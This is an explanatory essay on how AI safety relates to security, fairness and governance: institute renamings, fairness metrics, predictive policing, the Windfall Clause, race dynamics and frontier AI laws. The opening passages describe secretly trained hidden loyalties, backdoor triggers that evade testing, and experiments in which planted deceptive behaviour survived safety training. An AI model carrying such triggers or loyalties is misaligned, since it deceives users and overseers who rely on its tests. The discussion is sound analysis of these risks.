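An adversary who can alter the training process may not need to steal anything. Suppose an engineer at the fictional company secretly trains the agent to report software flaws correctly to everyone except the engineer's chosen victims. The agent now has a hidden loyalty, similar to those that could help a small group seize power. The company still controls the weights, but the engineer doesn't need to steal them because the company itself sells the agent to the victims.

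Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such behaviour. Jiang and colleagues describe "backdoor" attacks, in which someone plants a trigger during training and the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. If the trigger appeared in one of every ten million normal requests, a test of 100,000 normal requests would have only about a 1% chance of including it. The model could get a perfect score and still misbehave whenever the attacker used the trigger.

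More safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Großmann cites experiments from 2024 in which Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive behaviour in models. Some of the models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke it. Unlike the researchers, a developer facing a real case might not know there was anything to find. The experiments do not show how often anyone plants such behaviour in commercial models, or how easily they could do so unnoticed.

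Preventing the tampering may be easier than detecting it afterwards. A developer can record every change to the training data, require a second person to approve each one, and check that the model it releases is the one it tested. Those measures work against a single dishonest engineer. But an executive who controls both the engineers and the records could get around them, so guarding against the executive requires someone from outside the company.

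Alignment research depends on this kind of security. If an intruder can change a model between its final test and its release, the results of even a perfect alignment test may not apply to the model that customers receive.

### Two institutes change their names

Governments have also shifted their language from safety towards security. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the change. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for it.

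| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Added or emphasised | A criminal misuse team, run with the interior ministry; closer work with defence and cyber agencies | Assessing foreign AI and international competition; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of AI standards |
| Kept | Research on the most serious risks, including weapons and cyber attacks | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
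| Dropped | Any focus on bias or freedom of speech | The word "safety", which appears in none of the six tasks |

Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, said that the institute's work "won't change", although the same announcement excluded bias from its focus. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that his department would address bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, so the British meaning of security could still include misalignment.

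The AI Security Institute's stated mission is still broader than crime and national security. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways to reduce them. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the government announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. The government also renewed a partnership with Canada, whose own institute still has "Safety" in its name. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* commits the two to sharing evaluation methods and considering joint tests, so they are working on the same problems despite the different names.

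Lack of access to models may limit the British institute more than its name does. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had finished reviewing them. In September 2026 the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By October its scientists were testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

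The US centre now has a third name. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one changed little about the centre's official purpose.

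The centre's priorities differ from those of its British counterpart. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The first three concern adoption and competition.

The centre has nevertheless continued to test models for dangerous abilities. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and testing these helps show what a thief could do with the weights.

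In October Scale AI published a chemistry test, developed with the centre, of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

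The centre's resources are small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. At the time, the centre had no permanent head, and members of Congress had asked why it no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still publishes general guidance, and NIST lists a new document on handling incidents while companies train and test models, but the public can't learn from such guidance whether a particular model passed its tests.

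### Whose threats count as security?

Critics of the new names argue that "security" narrows safety to the threats that a state recognises. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* accepted that governments must deal with national security, but objected that the UK had cut bias from the institute's work after promising that it would address wider harms. *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* points to the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory and warns that military use of frontier models can endanger national security, because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) interprets the American change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

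Defenders reply that the important work has continued. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A specialised institute may also do better work than one responsible for every possible harm, and other bodies can take on the rest. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, dropped "safety" from its name in 2026 but kept a task group on bias.

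The reply is convincing only if those other bodies have enough staff, money and access to models. A competition for new ideas can produce a useful method for reducing discrimination, but it does not let anyone test an unreleased model.

"Security" can also have a wide meaning. Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work in China, use it for nearly everything in AI governance, including factual errors, bias, legal rights and accountability. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which may partly explain their choice. Because usage varies, an institute's list of tasks is a better guide to its scope than its name.

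Defenders face a harder problem when the state itself is the adversary. A government that wants a model to be secretly loyal to its leader is unlikely to list its own plan as a security threat. CAISI, for example, is assigned to look for backdoors in "adversaries'" AI systems. Its founding statement also promises to look for vulnerabilities in American systems, so its staff could search those for hidden loyalties, but they would need enough independence to report what they found. According to the Associated Press, two former officials said that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence.

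## Where does fairness belong?

When the British government renamed its AI institute, it removed bias from the institute's focus and left it to other programmes. Whether fairness belongs with AI safety depends partly on whether one means fairness in treatment, which concerns a system's decisions and errors, or fairness in distribution, which concerns wealth, power and risk. Gabriel notes that people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about which kind they mean.

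Making a system work equally well for everyone is a separate problem from sharing its benefits fairly. Even if the fictional company's security agent worked equally well on everyone's software, many town councils still could not afford it. A government could also tax the company and pay every citizen an equal dividend while the agent still missed more flaws in some groups' software. Better data and retraining could fix the agent's blind spot, but a town council that cannot pay needs a lower price, a subsidy or a public service.

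### Two measures that conflict

Even fairness in treatment has several meanings, and a system often cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan, and refuses everyone the system flags. Two groups, A and B, have 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 would fail to repay, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the people who would fail to repay and 20% of those who would repay.

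| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, refused | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, refused | 10 | 16 |
| Total refused | 50 | 32 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The system has equal error rates. In both groups, it wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would repay and approves 20% of the people who would not. It does not have equal predictive value, because a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B.

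The gap arises because the two groups start with different odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone will fail to repay by four (80% ÷ 20%) in both groups. In group A, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. In group B, they rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is 50%. A gap like this will appear in any system that has equal error rates across groups with different true rates, as long as it makes some correct flags and some false alarms.

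The bank could make the flags equally reliable by setting a stricter standard for flagging people in group B. Suppose the system then flags 12 of the 20 who would fail to repay and 3 of the 80 who would repay. Then 12 of the 15 flags are right, or 80%, the same as in group A. But an applicant who would repay has a 20% chance of refusal in group A and less than a 4% chance in group B.

A more accurate system reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the system flagged 95% of the people who would fail to repay and 5% of those who would repay, a flag would be correct 95% of the time in group A and about 83% of the time in group B.

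The bank cannot settle which measure to choose by collecting more data, because the measures protect people against different wrongs. An applicant who would repay has reason to care about the chance of being wrongly refused, while one whom the bank has already refused may care more about how reliable the flag was. The choice also depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If they received medical treatment instead of a refusal, the stricter standard would leave 40% of the sick people in group B untreated, compared with 20% in group A.

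The reason the true rates differ also matters. If members of group A fail to repay more often because employers discriminate against them, a bank that predicts repayment accurately will still pass that injustice on. It could lend to some people it would otherwise refuse, but then somebody has to decide who covers the losses.

Removing bias from language systems involves similar choices. Großmann describes a method that removed the association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. An algorithm can find both associations, but a person has to decide which is a harmful stereotype.

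### A feedback loop in policing

The loan example assumed that somebody knew the true rates. A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its next system learns only from the people it accepted. Predictive policing has a similar gap, since officers can only discover crime in the places they patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this gap can grow into the runaway loop that Großmann uses against alignment. It models the software as an urn of coloured balls. A police force has one officer and two districts, each with its own colour, and the mix of colours in the urn is the software's estimate of where crime happens. Every day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

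Even if the districts have equal crime rates, the mix of colours settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, the force is as likely to end up near a 90 to 10 split as near an even one.

A small real difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, a force that allocated patrols in proportion to those chances would send about 48% of them to the quieter district. In the model, the quieter district's share shrinks towards zero.

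Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues' formula implies that the quieter district gets about 46% of patrols, close to its proportionate share, if reports and officers' discoveries carry equal weight, and about 38% if reports carry only a tenth of the total weight.

The loop arises in this model even with accurate records, but the model is very simple, whereas a real force has many officers and can patrol several places at once. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a more realistic test. They simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the commercial system PredPol to look for drug crime, and compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. The software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the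 estimated pattern of drug use. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) adds that these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black. Both results come from simulations, so they show that the loop can happen but not how often it has distorted real patrols.

The remedies are again at least partly technical. In the model with equal crime rates, a police force that patrolled districts at random would learn that the rates were equal. Ensign and colleagues also show that correcting the data before it reaches the software can stop the loop and let the software learn the true rates. However, they assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, and residents might reasonably want something else, such as fewer patrols for minor drug offences.

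### What would everyone be owed?

Correcting a model's data would not determine who should own its profits. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider the most extreme version of this problem, in which superintelligence does almost all human work and economic growth speeds up enormously. They assume that such AI arrives and ask what would follow.

"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" considers how the prospect of superintelligence should shift the views of people who start from different theories of justice, without defending a particular theory. The approach is named after the mathematical map that gives a direction at every point. Someone who cares a lot about equality and someone who cares only a little might both have reason to shift their views in the same direction.

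| Special circumstance | Why it changes what people should want | Resulting demand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone bears the risk of catastrophe | People who took no part in building AI could die from it | Universal benefit: everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
| Wealth grows enormously | A tiny fraction of it could meet a great many needs | Epsilon-magnanimity: some resources go to every cause that meets little objection except its cost |
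| Wealth and power may change hands abruptly, and nobody knows who will win | Most people would prefer a secure share to a gamble | Continuity: institutions stay stable enough for people to make bargains in advance and avoid needless concentration |

The case for universal benefit uses the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger from superintelligence whether or not she agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if all goes well.

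Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. Six doublings at that pace would take about 210 years, but superintelligence might make this much faster. In a world that rich, the difference between the owners giving nothing and giving 0.1% would matter far more than the difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10%.

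Even if everyone had a guaranteed income, one company could still own nearly everything else. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also want a fairly wide distribution of power. They think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. This concern is separate from poverty, since even a comfortable person has little protection if they depend entirely on one owner's generosity and the owner withdraws it.

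The argument from risk is also incomplete, because a share of the gains compensates the girl only if she survives, and she might have refused the risk if asked. If imposing a risk of death requires consent, no payment is large enough to replace it, and fairness might require stopping the project or giving people like her a say in it.

### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could turn universal benefit into an obligation by promising in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract for this. It works like an income tax, with rates that rise as a company's profits make up more of world economic output.

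| Part of a company's profits, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that in 2060 a company earns $5 trillion and world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

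That payment would come to about $61 per person if it were divided among eight billion people. It would do far more good if distributors spent it on the world's poorest people or on workers who had lost their jobs, but it is far less than the basic income that Bostrom and colleagues imagine. The clause would also raise little from companies that are merely very profitable. With world output at its 2017 level of about $81 trillion, a company with $100 billion in profits would owe $190 million.

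The advance promise is meant to be cheap because nobody knows which company, if any, will earn such profits, so each can treat the cost as unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching the 2060 example, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They argue that American courts would allow such a promise because they judge a donation by what managers could expect when they agreed to it. Share options work the same way. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

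One objection is that governments should tax the windfall instead, because voters can hold a government to account for its spending. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a few willing companies can sign a contract sooner than a political majority can reform the tax system. They add that the money can cross borders, whereas a country usually spends its taxes at home. The clause could also excuse a company whose combined payments and taxes became too high.

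Evasion is a harder problem. A company could report little profit by moving profits to a subsidiary or spending its income on expansion. It might also break the contract, and a company rich enough to owe half a trillion dollars would be hard to beat in court. O'Keefe and colleagues say that careful drafting can solve part of this but that the clause probably cannot deal with a company determined to ignore the law. They also leave open who would distribute the money.

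*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way to share AI profits and adds that a payment could be compensation as well as charity, because generative AI gets much of its value from text, images and other work that people produced over centuries. This reason for sharing would favour the people whose work trained the models, while compensation for risk would go to everyone.

The proposals from 2025 described earlier are less voluntary. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a tax on revenue, which is harder to hide through spending than profit is. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour a treaty between rival states. Unlike a donation, a treaty could cover military and political power, but the governments would need to trust each other enough to sign it.

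The amount of redistribution needed depends on who gains. O'Keefe and colleagues expect automation to favour shareholders over workers, because it raises the return on capital and a small part of the population owns most capital. If so, labour's share of national income should fall. That share has held steady in the United States through many earlier waves of automation, so a lasting drop would be an important sign that AI was different. Some unfairness would not show up in labour's share, however, because pay could shift from junior to senior workers without changing it.

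### Is fairness part of safety?

The simplest reason to count unfairness as a safety problem is that it hurts people. A person whom police repeatedly stop because of a faulty prediction has been harmed by AI, and the broad sense of "AI safety" covers any such harm. The methods also overlap, since a developer can measure error rates for different groups before release, just as it tests for other faults.

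Unfair distribution might also make the world more dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people who keep a decent standard of living are less likely to support drastic political responses to automation. The research they cite on unemployment, instability and terrorism makes this plausible but doesn't establish how people would react to AI.

Even so, fairness and safety can call for opposite actions, because sharing harm equally is a different aim from reducing it. Suppose the bank's system misjudged 10% of one group and 20% of another. The bank could equalise the error rates by making the system worse for the first group, which would be fairer by that measure but would harm more people. Similarly, a company could promise everyone on Earth an equal share of its profits and then release a model that killed them. When the two aims conflict, someone has to weigh one against the other.

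For institutions, the overlap in methods may matter more than the definition. A government institute that already has access to unreleased models could check their error rates for different groups with modest extra effort. That is a good reason to include bias in its work. The same institute would have no particular skill in designing taxes or treaties.

### Is it a separate matter of justice?

Bostrom and colleagues list AI safety under "efficiency", which concerns the total benefit, and the fair sharing of benefits under "allocation", which concerns how people divide that total. Even a society that had solved every safety problem would still have to decide how much of the benefit a superintelligence's owner could keep.

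Political philosophy has long studied such questions, and some of its answers apply directly to AI. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice govern AI systems in some social settings, so those systems must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A system could therefore be unjust even if it worked as its designers intended and injured nobody.

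Treating distribution as a separate question makes sense as long as the people who answer it talk to the people who study risk. If sharing AI's benefits with everyone is compensation for danger, what a company owes depends on how dangerous its AI is. Safety research that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would also reduce the compensation owed to the girl in Azerbaijan, though she might have a claim to a share on other grounds. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), ethics and safety researchers mostly work separately on how to distribute AI's benefits worldwide.

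Developers also influence distribution well before a legislature can, by deciding which languages a model handles well, what it costs and whether anyone can download its weights. If a government leaves fairness until after the technology exists, many of these decisions may be hard to reverse.

### Aligned to whom?

Alignment raises a question of fairness, because an AI system that serves many people has to choose whose wishes to follow when they conflict. Suppose a thousand patients each have an AI assistant that books the earliest appointment at a clinic. Every assistant does what its user wants, but patients without assistants wait for months. Following the users' intentions doesn't settle how much weight the assistants should give to everyone else.

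The assistants are aligned by Christiano's definition, and the unfairness is a separate problem, but they might not be aligned under the wider usage. Either way, the developer has to decide how they will behave.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that people can first learn how to align AI with any values and choose the values later. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. This fits moral theories on which people should maximise something, such as total happiness, better than theories on which some acts are forbidden whatever their benefits. The choice of method could therefore narrow the choice of values. Learning values from people's behaviour doesn't postpone the choice either, because somebody must decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who act cruelly.

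Gabriel also rejects the idea of finding the true moral theory and building it into AI. Even if someone found it, reasonable people would still disagree, and a powerful system that enforced it would impose one group's values on everyone else. Gabriel instead considers several ways to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

One approach is to build on what people already agree about. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, for different reasons in each. But the rights with the widest support mainly forbid harm and give little guidance about what AI should do. Agreement on broader principles may be shallow. A review of 84 ethical codes for AI found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but interpreted them differently. Private companies had written the largest share of the codes,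 and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

Another method is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might insist on human control. Since any of them could be poor, they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this view would count AI as aligned only if it brought the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

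That strong version uses the word "alignment" very broadly. The fictional company's security agent would be misaligned because poor hospitals could not afford it, and the company could make it better aligned by cutting the price, without changing the model. Calling this alignment may draw developers' attention to poverty, but it gives the people who train models a problem they mostly cannot solve.

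People could also vote on the principles. Voting gives each person an equal say and can make the result legitimate, but it does not always produce a clear answer. Suppose three equally large groups are deciding how a model should respond to questions about a dangerous hobby:

- One group would most like the model to answer, then to answer with a warning, then to refuse.
- Another would most like a warning, then a refusal, then a plain answer.
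- The remaining group would most like a refusal, then a plain answer, and thinks that warnings only make a reckless answer look responsible.

Two-thirds of the voters prefer an answer to a warning, two-thirds prefer a warning to a refusal, and two-thirds prefer a refusal to an answer. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Gabriel cites many theorems about such difficulties and concludes that a perfect voting system probably does not exist, though public debate can still eliminate poor proposals.

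*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops the idea of a fair process further, arguing that AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of one. It objects to two popular targets for alignment, people's intentions and the rule that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, as with the clinic appointments, and that both fail to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that the principles a fair process produces might vary with local customs and with the task.

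According to Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, current alignment methods do not meet this standard. In an article that the research group MINT summarises in *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, they examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles. They argue that none of these methods gives a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality.

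Großmann accepts that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values but argues that it only moves the problem, because people must then agree on what makes a process fair. Großmann is right that disagreement will remain, but the move can still be useful, since people who disagree deeply about policy often accept the result of an election or a trial. However, they usually do so where courts and electoral rules already exist, and no comparable institution covers everyone affected by a global AI system.

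A fair process can also reach an unjust result. Past majorities supported practices that most people now condemn, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. Rights that a vote cannot remove would protect minorities, and regular reviews would let people correct mistakes. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude that neither experts alone nor a purely democratic process may be enough. They favour combining expert judgement with public participation, with institutional safeguards against any one actor monopolising AI.

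Those safeguards matter because a company that controls a model can ignore the result of even a fair vote. Alignment, in the wider sense of the term, includes deciding whose values a model should follow, but making a developer accept that decision takes laws, contracts or some other outside power over the developer.

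## Is governance a separate problem, or the means of solving the others?

Governance can be a means of solving the other problems because it can get developers to apply safeguards that already exist but take time or money. An outside body with the power to make a developer respect a vote on its model's values could also make the developer test the model, guard the weights and check its customers.

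Governance is also a separate problem. Even if engineers knew how to build every safeguard, developers racing each other could leave them out. A company or government could use a faultless model to gain power over everyone else, and a regulator could lack the staff, legal authority or independence to stop it. These problems come from people and institutions, so no change to a model would remove them.

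The fictional company's security agent illustrates both readings. If the agent attacks suppliers and the company knows how to stop it but hasn't, a law can make the company install the fix. The law is only a means here, since nobody would need it if the company had acted voluntarily. Governance is a separate problem if the agent has no faults and the company uses it to spy on the legislators who write its rules. Retraining could make the agent refuse, but the company controls the training and wants the spying to continue, so the remedy has to restrain the company.

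As a means of solving the other problems, governance is limited by what engineers can do. A law that required proof of alignment would at present amount to a ban on powerful models, because no test can prove that a model is aligned. Treating governance as a means can also conflict with treating it as a separate problem, because an authority that can block any dangerous model could use the same power to favour its friends or keep the best models for itself.

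### Dafoe's theory of impact

In 2020 Allan Dafoe argued that people such as company heads, generals, diplomats and AI researchers will at some point make decisions with very large consequences, and that work on AI governance helps if it improves those decisions. It could give these people a technical solution or a strategic insight, but also a shared understanding of the danger or an adviser they already trust.

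Dafoe contrasts two views of what governance research is for. On the "product" view, its value lies in answering a specific question, as when vaccine research produces a vaccine. On the "field-building" view, most of the value lies in the expertise, contacts and authority that researchers gain and can use later. He guesses that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than the written product.

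His main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped people such as the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have predicted, including espionage, misunderstandings and the personalities involved. A treaty drafted decades earlier would have been of little use, whereas experts who understood the problem could adapt. The negotiations failed anyway, so the example is better evidence that expertise is necessary than that it is sufficient. The theory is also hard to test, because people running a programme with no visible results can always say they are building expertise.

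Dafoe thinks governance and technical work can partly replace each other. If competition eases, developers have more time to work on alignment, and if alignment becomes easier, competition does less damage. Governance and technical work can also support each other, for example when engineers invent ways for rivals to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

How much of AI safety is a governance problem depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from one superintelligent system, Dafoe would concentrate on helping the few groups likely to build it do so safely, and governance would be largely a means of solving the other problems. If AI is more like electricity, and changes wages, warfare and surveillance over many years, the danger is spread across society, and most of the work would concern institutions themselves.

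### A race between two developers

A simple game shows how a race can keep two companies from installing a safeguard they both want. Companies A and B are about to release similar models, and each must decide whether to delay its release by two months to install the safeguard. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B skips the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
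| A skips the safeguard | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B installs the safeguard, A gets 4 by skipping it and 3 by installing it too. If B skips it, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by installing. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both installed it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers can end up there without being malicious or ignorant of the danger.

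A penalty of more than 1 for skipping makes being careful the better choice for each company, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 2, a company whose rival is careful gets 3 for being careful and 2 for skipping. If its rival skips, it gets 1 for being careful and 0 for skipping. If regulators catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 4 to have the same effect.

The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If B is in a country without the rule, A installs the safeguard and gets 1 while B skips it and gets 4. A's model is safer than before, but A has a strong reason to lobby against the law.

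Verification does not help if the companies play only once, because A gains by skipping even when it can see that B is careful. It can help if they play repeatedly. Suppose that after each release there is an 80% chance of another, and each company promises to be careful until it discovers that the other has skipped, and to skip from then on. A company that keeps the promise can expect a total of 15. If it cheats and its rival finds out before the next release, it can expect 12. If it can hide the cheating for four releases, it can expect about 15.9, which is more than it would get by keeping the promise. Inspections make the promise credible by shortening the time a company can hide its cheating. They are much less useful if the companies believe that one release will decide the race, since there may be no later chance to retaliate.

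A binding agreement can work even for a single release. If A and B sign a contract under which anyone who skips pays the other 2, skipping against a careful rival yields only 2 and being careful against one who skips yields 3, so each company does best by being careful. The contract needs a court that can establish what happened and collect the money. Companies in one country have such a court, but rival states usually do not.

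The payoffs will not always be the same. Dafoe notes that competitive pressure is strongest when rivals are level, because a little extra effort may then decide who wins. If skipping alone had a payoff of only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrusted the product, each company would prefer to be careful as long as it expected the other to be. Reliable information about the rival could then be enough to keep both careful.

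Some people conclude that the market will take care of safety. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, partly accepts this argument. Customers do pay for some kinds of safety, such as a model that doesn't delete their files. Dafoe replies that the concern is whatever safety companies still neglect after doing everything that helps them win.

Much of the safety work that companies neglect protects people who are not their customers. Kolt (2024) gives two reasons why AI companies underinvest in safety: they are under pressure to outpace competitors, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. The game includes only the pressure from competitors. If each company got 3.5 when both skipped safety work, they would agree to skip it, and the public would bear the risk. An agreement between the companies would not protect the public in that case,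 but legal liability could make them pay for the damage.

### What current rules cover

Most current rules treat governance as a means of solving the other problems. Every rule in the table below is a form of governance, so the table's governance entries cover only AI races, concentrated power and weak institutions.

| Rule | Date | Legal force | Covers | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, for high-risk uses later | Binding | Alignment, misuse, security, fairness in treatment; weak institutions in part, through a new AI Office | Fairness in distribution; military races |
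| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Alignment, misuse, security | Fairness as a named risk; races and concentrated power |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding | Alignment, misuse, security | Fairness in treatment; races and concentrated power |
| California's ban on AI-only firing decisions | 2026 | Binding | Fairness in treatment | The other four problems; fairness in distribution |
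| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in force January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Binding | Alignment, misuse and security, each in part; weak institutions in part, through audits and reports | Fairness; races and concentrated power |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Binding | Alignment, misuse, security | Fairness; races and concentrated power |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Alignment, misuse, security | Fairness; concentrated power; any penalty for racing |

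The EU's law has the widest scope because it sets duties for uses such as hiring and lending, where a biased system can do a lot of damage, and separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice names four risks that its signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control is mainly an alignment problem, and the other three are mainly misuse. The law does not apply to military systems, so it cannot slow a race between armed forces.

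The American state laws on frontier models focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have copied it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which the other two laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have become a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in all three states.

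The Illinois law shows how legislation can cover only part of a problem. In the version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

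The definition therefore seems to exclude a criminal who closely supervises an agent while it attacks a power grid, although this is an obvious case of misuse. The security provisions have a similar gap. A large developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but it might not have to report a spy who copied them, because a theft counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to injury, death or one of the catastrophes above.

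The law also excludes the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it requires a single incident. A separate clause excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Biased decisions fall outside the law because they rarely cause a catastrophe on this scale.

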